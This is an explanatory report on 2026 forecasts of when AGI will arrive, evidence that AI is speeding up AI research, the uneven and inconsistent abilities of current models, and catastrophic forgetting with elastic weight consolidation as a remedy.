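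The narrowness of the new range is harder to justify. His range was five years wide at Davos, three in New Delhi, two at Stanford and one in October. Some narrowing is natural as an event gets closer, and "two to three years" is about as wide as "five to eight" in proportion to the wait. But if scaling might be enough and two breakthroughs might be needed, the dates for those two cases could easily be more than a year apart.

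## Other forecasts, and the evidence on how fast AI is improving

In February 2026, Hassabis's forecast of five to eight years was close to what many outsiders expected. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2029 and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2033, according to a list of forecasts compiled by jdinkla. The middle of Hassabis's range was August 2032. By November, several forecasters outside the laboratories had moved their forecasts to around 2027 or 2028, and the most detailed of these forecasts relied on evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

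### The other speakers in New Delhi

Sam Altman told the summit on 19 February that early versions of true superintelligence might be a couple of years away. If so, he said, by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. He gave no probability and based the date on OpenAI's current rate of progress. His second claim is about total capacity, so it could come true even if no single system had all the abilities that Hassabis requires.

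Dario Amodei was also in New Delhi, but he had explained his forecast more fully at Davos four weeks earlier. In 2025 he had predicted that by 2026 or 2027 a single model would match Nobel laureates in many fields and be able to do whatever a person can. At Davos, according to Digital Watch's transcript, he said he didn't think the prediction would turn out to be "that far off". He expected models good at programming and AI research to help build the next generation, which would help build the one after that. He thought AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. He could easily see the whole process taking a few years, but found it very hard to see it taking longer.

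Yann LeCun, who spoke at the same research symposium as Hassabis, expects a much longer wait. jdinkla quotes him as saying "at least a decade, probably much more". He bases this forecast on his view that large language models are the wrong design. If he is right, faster progress with language models will not bring human-level AI much closer, unless those models help researchers find a better design.

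### Forecasts later in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave the most cautious of the large forecasts. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Between 20 April and 11 May, it asked the panel for the probability that, before 2100, most of its members would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

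The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it does happen, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, though people often quote them as the years in which the panel expects it. Assuming AGI does arrive this century, the experts gave a 25% chance that it comes before 2039, 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On that rough calculation, the experts' chance of AGI reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

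At the other extreme is the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly improves itself. Although 2027 was the authors' single most likely year when they published it, their median dates were later. Those dates have since moved both later and earlier. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead) reported that the authors' dates had become only slightly earlier.

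Three months later, their forecasts had moved much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given only even odds of it before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

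They used several methods. One extends the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line and gives July or September 2027. Another extends what laboratory staff say about how much AI speeds up their work and gives mid-2028. Their full model, in which AI also speeds up its own development, gives a median of February 2027, counting only the runs that match the acceleration seen in November. These methods share much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they later inferred. An error that large is a good reason both to revise the model and to be cautious about its new dates.

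In November, Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) that the forecasting group Sentinel had also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier in the year, five of Sentinel's forecasters had given median dates for advanced AI of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed many AI researchers, shortened his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil was more sceptical in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel published two weeks later.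 Erdil gave a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

### How much the definitions matter

These forecasters were predicting different events, and wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. They asked the rest the same question about every occupation, and the median answer was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be nearly the same, but they were 69 years apart. That gap is wider than the one between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

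However, definitions do not explain the gap between those two groups. The AI Futures Project's later milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, is harder to reach than the panel's, AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of them. Yet the project gave its milestone about even odds before 2028, while the panel's experts gave theirs roughly a 20% chance by 2039. The panel's price limit and its requirement that most members agree might account for a few years of the gap. The panel also answered in the spring, before the autumn's results. The rest looks like real disagreement about how fast AI can improve.

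| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, February | All human cognitive abilities | Maybe 2031 to 2034 | Personal judgement |
| Altman, February | Early superintelligence | Perhaps a couple of years | Current rate of progress |
| Amodei, January | Nobel level across many fields | 2026 or 2027, or not long after | AI speeding up AI research |
| LeCun, undated | Human-level AI | At least a decade | Argument about design |
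| Expert panel, April–May | 90th-percentile professional in all non-physical jobs | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Survey |
| Superforecasters, April–May | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Survey |
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Trends and a model |
| AI Futures Project, November | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Trends and a model |
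| Sentinel, November | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Group judgement |
| Patel, November | Best experts in every field | By 2030 | Personal judgement |
| Erdil, November | Better than any expert, through rapid self-improvement | 20% before 2029 | Personal judgement |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 | Personal judgement |

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The biggest single reason for the AI Futures Project's new dates was a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before, without mentioning that the estimate covered only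 well-specified tasks.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks assessing how fast Anthropic is improving its models, interviewed about fifteen people at the company and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the results. The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference arose because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less closely tuned to the benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

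A faster rise in scores does not show that AI caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check that judgement well because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

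Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* provides independent support for some acceleration. It found that several measures had clearly risen faster since 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But that acceleration began before most of the help from AI that METR describes, and the measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Hassabis had made the same distinction between tasks at Davos.

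By contrast, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which his former laboratory at Google published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

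Six weeks later, Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find errors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process could run by itself.

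Both accounts could be true. AI could have contributed a great deal to each new model while overall progress stayed on its old trend, for example because improvements were getting harder to find. Google also released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, three of them after Argon, so Kavukcuoglu had more recent work to draw on. But he was explaining his company's success to a newspaper, and frequent releases do not show that each model is a larger improvement. The October report is better evidence on whether Google DeepMind had sped up, because it compared the rate of progress with the past.

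### The feedback argument and what limits it

The argument for AGI arriving very soon is that better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. How far this goes depends on how much of the research AI can speed up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used METR's estimate to infer how much AI must already be helping. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

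A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training methods use that power. Researchers call the product of the two "effective compute", and its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. If the two used to contribute equally, and growth in effective compute doubles while computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must grow three times as fast as before. Cotra allows for other assumptions and uses a range of two to three times.

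Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally, in a standard economic formula:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With no extra computing power, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so researchers need more help to keep up the pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now has to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff there informally report a factor of about twelve. The two figures are encouragingly close, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain.

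If the acceleration keeps compounding, Cotra's simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But the acceleration might not continue, because by the same formula a tenfold increase in labour makes discovery only about three times as fast if computing power for experiments stays the same. Amodei listed other physical limits at Davos, such as chip manufacturing and the time it takes to train a model.

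The formula may also be too generous, because it assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. In an online discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, participants considered a stricter case in which research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can only double the output, because the other half takes as long as before. Much of the disagreement about a rapid takeoff is over which description is more accurate. If AI can make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing better ones or learning more from each, the feedback can continue for a long time. If it can't, the feedback slows until the laboratory gets more chips.

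That makes research judgement, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running, especially important. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI typically matched a median researcher at this by September 2026, but that is a modelled result, not a direct measurement. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers had seen "signs of life". Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Epoch AI had tested six models on eleven tasks from its own work and concluded that the models could "not yet" automate that work. In November, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

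In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. This supports forecasts of much faster AI research, but it supports Hassabis's two to three years less directly because he also requires scientific creativity and consistency. Faster research might produce both, but benchmarks of well-specified tasks cannot show that it is.

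### Do laboratory leaders gain from short dates?

People who run AI companies have an incentive to say that AGI is near, because it helps them raise money, recruit staff and get the attention of governments. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) noted that industry leaders were predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, well before the dates given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Leaders don't have to face a penalty for a wrong forecast, and their companies will already have raised the money by the time it proves wrong.

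This is a good reason to discount such forecasts, but it does not explain Hassabis's very well. He had the same interest as Altman and Amodei for years and usually gave later dates. In April 2025, however, Kokotajlo and colleagues listed the heads of all three laboratories as predicting AGI within five years. The incentive also cannot explain why Hassabis shortened his forecast in October 2026, when he no longer ran Google DeepMind, although he still worked for Alphabet and so had some interest in its success.

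Companies do not always benefit from forecasting that AGI will arrive soon. Amodei said at Davos that Hassabis's longer timeline would be better for the world, and in September he called on the industry to slow down (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress at twice the earlier rate, which gave the company a reason to prefer a lower number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

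Forecasters who do not run laboratories moved in the same direction as Hassabis, which is the better reply to the charge of self-interest. However, these forecasters are not fully independent of the laboratories or of each other. The AI Futures Project relied heavily on METR, which relied on data that Anthropic chose to share. The project also campaigns for a pause in AI development, and an early date for AGI makes a pause seem more urgent. Hassabis was not following METR, because AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists his new forecast under 22 October, two weeks before METR published its assessment.

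Past accuracy gives a more direct way to judge how much to discount the leaders' forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress, AI experts had somewhat underestimated it, and company leaders had overestimated it only slightly. In a September 2025 paper, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts from a tournament it held in 2022. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks, as the institute recounts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set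 of seven famous questions, until about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before.

Benjamin Todd has a stake in this result, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. Benchmarks also suit forecasters who expect fast progress, because developers work hard to raise the scores. Todd's rule of thumb, which is useful despite these reservations, is that what company leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen. If Hassabis's two to three years also took one to three times as long, AGI would arrive between October 2028 and October 2035. The rule comes from much shorter forecasts, so it may not hold over several years, but the range includes all of Hassabis's original five to eight years.

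## "Jagged intelligence": uneven and inconsistent ability

Hassabis uses "jagged" to describe two faults, unevenness and inconsistency. The Tribune quotes him as saying in New Delhi that today's systems are very good at certain things and very poor at others, "including sometimes the same things". A model is uneven if it does brilliantly at one task and badly at another that people find easier. It is inconsistent if it answers a question correctly but gets it wrong when someone repeats or rewords it. NDTV's headline, *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*, describes only the unevenness.

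A model can be uneven without being inconsistent, and the reverse is also possible. A model that solved every algebra problem but miscounted the objects in every picture would be uneven but consistent, and its users could learn to do the counting themselves. If a model instead got 90% of questions right in every subject, it would be even but inconsistent, and someone would have to check all its answers.

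### Gold medals and easy sums

The Olympiad result that Hassabis mentioned dates from July 2025. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for school students, who have nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. An advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning model, solved five of the six and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's own markers graded its proofs. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, based on marking by three former medallists. Neither system solved the sixth problem.

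*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, contains a well-known example of an easy problem that some models of the time got wrong. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but those models subtracted five and answered 185.

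The contrast was a little unfair in 2025, because the systems that reached gold were special versions with hours to answer, while the chatbots that people caught making silly mistakes answered in seconds. By late 2026, the contrast applied to released models too. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record for mathematics on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Yet in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception that included Astra, accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%.

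### Where the term comes from

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results. On a task the researchers designed to be just beyond its abilities, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Tasks that seemed equally hard to people could fall on either side of this boundary, which the researchers called the "jagged technological frontier".

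Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote of "jagged intelligence" in 2024. One of his examples was that leading models wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) credits both Dell'Acqua and Karpathy with the idea. In the last 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, Hassabis said that "sometimes people call it" jagged intelligence, and he gave chess as another example of something language models were surprisingly bad at.

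### Why models are uneven

Some of the oddest mistakes come from the way text and pictures enter the network. Before a language model receives text, software cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with a number, so a word like "strawberry" may reach the network as two or three numbers instead of as letters. The network can count the letters only if it has learned from other text how each token is spelled. Hassabis gave this as a reason models sometimes miscounted the letters in words.

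Similarly, an encoder turns small patches of an image into lists of numbers. If the encoder loses the exact count of mugs on a table, the model can't recover that count by reasoning afterwards.

The training data are uneven as well. People write a lot about mathematics and programming but seldom write down what anyone can see at a glance. Hassabis told the podcast's presenter, Hannah Fry, that much of what we know about space and movement is hard to put into words and so rarely appears in text.

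Reinforcement learning adds to the imbalance because it needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can easily check a sum or run a piece of code millions of times, but nobody has an equally easy way to check whether a chart is clear. Hassabis pointed out that in mathematics and coding, models can also generate their own practice material, since a program can verify it.

Ease of checking does not explain all of the unevenness, though. Software engineering and mathematics are both fairly easy to check, yet Lee reports that Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 for software engineering, although it was behind Astra overall. Presumably the companies focused on different skills.

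### Why models are inconsistent

A model's answer can change from one try to the next because the software usually picks each token partly at random from those the network rates as likely. Rewording a question can also change the answer because the network responds to details a person would ignore. This probably explains the mistake in the kiwi problem. Almost every number in a school maths problem is needed for the answer, so a model trained on thousands of these problems may learn to use every number it finds.

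A person who made such a slip might notice it when rereading the answer. Hassabis said on the podcast that models did not always use their thinking time to double-check. He compared them to someone having a bad day who says the first thing that comes to mind. He thought the field was perhaps "only 50% of the way there".

He also thought that developers could fix each cause separately, "and then you can see what's left". How much is left matters for his forecast. Ordinary engineering will gradually remove jaggedness if it is a collection of unrelated faults, but if models lack some general ability to detect their own errors, users would keep finding new mistakes as developers fixed the old ones.

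Progress on written questions suggests that engineering can do a lot to reduce jaggedness. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions, many of them trick questions, on which nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. Its makers have crossed out a statement on their website that these people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%. Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, tried the next version of that model before its release. His *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) called it "almost" AGI, using AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He wrote that the remaining jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That may be true of text, but two weeks later Kelly and colleagues published evidence that the best models still made simple errors with pictures.

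### Humanity's First Exam

GPT-5's score of 57 out of 100 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues is an average of ten scores, which hides how uneven its abilities are. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, penalises gaps between abilities. It would give GPT-5 zero overall, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. That is too harsh to be much use, but a reader's comment below an Epoch AI article cites a milder version that lowers GPT-5 from 57% to roughly 24%.

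Testers have to ask the same question repeatedly to measure inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues at Google collected elementary AI mistakes that people had posted on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. Each question had to be simple to explain and easy to solve without special knowledge, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from a capable model. At least one of five models available in May and June 2026 also had to answer it incorrectly at least once in four tries. One published question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

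The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Under the strict scoring method, a model attempts each question four times and gets credit for a family only if all sixteen answers are right (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

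The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on that measure with 92.4% of families, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 80.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 was outside the top five with 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. These figures do not show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the team chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly.

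Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged positions, directions or paths in 31% of cases and miscounted objects in another 23%. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, which makes sense if the encoder has already lost the detail the question depends on. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a study of intuitive visual reasoning, supports this explanation. It attributes 53% of 8,573 failed first attempts to misperceiving something visible, 41% to failing to infer something hidden, and only 5% to failures of abstract reasoning.

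### Why 97% on one try can mean 86% on five

Suppose that a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly, and that each try is independent of the others, like separate rolls of a die. The chance that it gets five out of five right is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.86

A 3% risk of error on one try becomes a 14% risk of at least one error in five tries. So a small error rate matters a lot when a job has many steps or a company uses a model thousands of times a day.

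The top five models also averaged about 86% on the exam's strict measure, but the match is a coincidence, because the exam required sixteen right answers. If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, all sixteen would succeed only about 61% of the time. The models did much better because their errors are not independent.

A model uses the same weights and the same encoder every time, so a picture that misleads it once will probably mislead it again. In the extreme case, a model would always fail the same three questions out of a hundred and always get the other 97 right, so it would score 97% whether it had to answer each question correctly on one try or on all sixteen. Real models fail some questions every time and get others right on most tries but not all.

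Different models also fail on the same questions. *HumanSightBench* tested eight models three times on each of 2,876 questions before adding Astra to the comparison. On 16% of the questions, every model failed all three times. If the errors had been independent, eight models that were right only a fifth of the time would have failed every try on about 0.5% of the questions. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, when five or more models failed a task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. Having a second model check the first is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

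### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests whether models can do the jobs of its own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported the October results in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They marked each piece of work against the requirements an employee would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it.

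The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. When Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. But Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt.

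*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models for the November round. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have them check their own work.

The two leading models were roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but at this work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Astra led by almost 19 points on Humanity's First Exam. Epoch AI's test covers a few tasks at one organisation and partly rewards knowing its house style, so the size of the gap may not mean much. But the reversal is a good example of uneven ability. An employer could not have predicted from the index or the exam which model was better at Epoch AI's work.

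### Is it fair to expect consistency?

Hassabis said at the Indian Institute of Science that a true general intelligence should not be jagged. This is hard to reconcile with his argument from the brain, because human ability is jagged too. Most people recognise a friend's face instantly but cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, which any pocket calculator can do. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that people find easy, so the failures they found were bound to look absurd. A test of tasks that are easy for computers would produce many absurd human failures.

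People are also inconsistent, even at work they have trained for. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews about a century of research on how people mark exams. In one study, 28 graders of computing work used the same marking scheme but hardly agreed with each other and were inconsistent when they re-marked the same work. In a British medical exam, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

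Faisal reports that people also made mistakes on Humanity's First Exam, with human raters averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. The selection of questions even favoured the raters, because the exam kept only questions that at least three of the four people who tried them got right. The raters' average covers only single attempts, so it doesn't show whether people are more consistent than the models.

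One reply is that human errors are at least more predictable. A person who can solve an Olympiad problem can almost certainly count coffee mugs. Employers rely on this kind of inference when they hire someone because of a degree and assume the person can also read a calendar. A model's Olympiad score does not support the same inference, so its users have to test simple abilities separately.

The reply is less convincing for individual answers. *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026) compared people's patterns of answers on a reasoning test and a later retest. The estimated distance between one person's test and another person's retest was 11.48 units. The distance between a person's own test and retest was 2.44 units, or about a fifth, smaller. People evidently have stable reasoning habits, but their earlier answers only moderately help predict their later ones.

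AI errors are also becoming easier to predict. Most of the remaining simple mistakes involve positions, directions and counting in pictures, so users who know this can check for them. Human mistakes seem more predictable partly because people have spent their whole lives around them and only a few years around those of chatbots. But each new model makes somewhat different mistakes, so users have to keep relearning what to check.

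A stronger reason for holding machines to a higher standard is that copies of a model share its errors. Organisations deal with human mistakes by asking a second person to check the work, which helps because two people often make different mistakes. But a thousand copies of one model will tend to misread the same picture in the same way.

Hassabis's standard makes most sense as a minimum level for every ability. His definition of AGI includes all human cognitive capabilities, so an AGI should not fall well below ordinary people at anything they can do. It need not be equally good at everything, since no person is. The best models may already meet this standard on short written questions, but they do not yet meet it when counting the objects in a picture.

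## Continual learning: models that do not learn after release

Continual learning means that a model keeps learning from experience after release and retains what it learns without losing earlier skills. It was the first gap Hassabis listed in New Delhi, where he called today's systems "frozen". In an interview a few weeks earlier, he said today's AI has a "goldfish brain", according to heise. A chatbot can look something up on the internet, but what it finds doesn't change the model and is gone after the session.

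Hassabis has known about this problem since at least 2016, when he co-wrote a DeepMind paper with Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and others. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* called the lack of algorithms for continual learning "a key barrier to the development of artificial general intelligence".

### Why developers freeze the weights

A developer could keep training a model after releasing it. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses older skills because training on new material changes the weights they depend on. After many updates, a network can also become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) treats forgetting and loss of plasticity as parts of one process, because each update also changes how the network will respond to later ones.

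Testing is another reason models don't learn after release. Developers run benchmarks on a model and hire people to try to make it misbehave, and companies that build products on it run their own tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the biggest drawback of continual learning is losing the benefit of this testing, because each result applies only to the exact weights tested. It proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file. But learning is meant to change a model's behaviour, and the old safety tests can't fully cover new behaviour, even if the file is the same.

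Learning from users also raises privacy and safety problems. A shared model trained on one hospital's records might later repeat them to someone outside the hospital, and nobody has a simple way to remove a single record from the weights. Malicious users could teach the model to behave badly. A separate copy for each customer would keep their data apart, but someone would have to test every copy.

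Even honest feedback is hard to use. When a user tells a chatbot that an email it drafted is too long, the complaint might apply only to that email, to all of the user's emails or to everyone's. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single comment can call for several changes, each suitable only in some situations, or can give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

### How a network forgets

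Forgetting can happen in a network with only two weights. Suppose the network multiplies each of its two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 0.

In task A, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right answer is 2. Training raises the first weight to 2. The second weight stays at 0 because it has no effect when its input is 0.

In task B, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 0, but the network outputs 2. Because the inputs are equal, the training method lowers both weights by the same amount, until they are 1 and −1. The network now gets task B right, but on task A it outputs 1 instead of 2.

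The network could have handled both tasks. With weights of 2 and −2, it would output 2 on task A and 0 on task B. Ordinary training missed that solution because nothing in task B's data showed that task A depended on the first weight.

The usual way to prevent this is to mix the old examples with the new ones. That works, but as Kirkpatrick and colleagues noted, the store of old examples has to grow with the number of tasks.

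### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a method that needs no old examples, called elastic weight consolidation. They took the idea from the brain, where some connections between neurons become harder to change once an animal has learned a skill. Their method estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and makes the important ones harder to move. While the network learns task B, training minimises

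total loss = loss on B + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢᴬ)²

A loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. The first term is what ordinary training on task B would minimise by itself. The rest is a penalty, which the method works out for each weight and adds up, as the symbol Σᵢ indicates:

- θᵢ is the present value of weight number i, and θᵢᴬ is the value it had at the end of task A. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between them, like the energy in a stretched spring.
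- Fᵢ is the stiffness of that weight's spring. It comes from a statistical quantity called Fisher information and is large if a small change to the weight would greatly change the network's answers on task A.
- λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one.

In the two-weight example, F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, which had no effect on task A. A spring therefore holds the first weight at 2, while the second is free to move. Training settles at 2 and −2, which solves both tasks. If both weights had equally stiff springs, with λ at 4 and squared error as the loss, the network would end up at 1.5 and −0.5 and get both tasks wrong.

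The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change beliefs. Beliefs about which weight values are plausible after task A become the starting point for task B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated these beliefs with a bell curve for each weight, centred on θᵢᴬ and narrower where F is larger. The logarithm of a bell curve contains a squared distance from its centre, which gives the penalty.

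The researchers tested elastic weight consolidation on images of handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels in a new fixed order. With ordinary training, the network lost its ability to do the old tasks. Holding every weight near its old value with equal strength protected the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. Elastic weight consolidation let the network learn new tasks while retaining the old ones.

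They also trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, counting human-level play at a game as one point. Without the method, the total stayed below one point out of ten. With it, the network learned several games but did worse than ten networks trained separately. A module that identified the current game and a few weights reserved for each game also helped.

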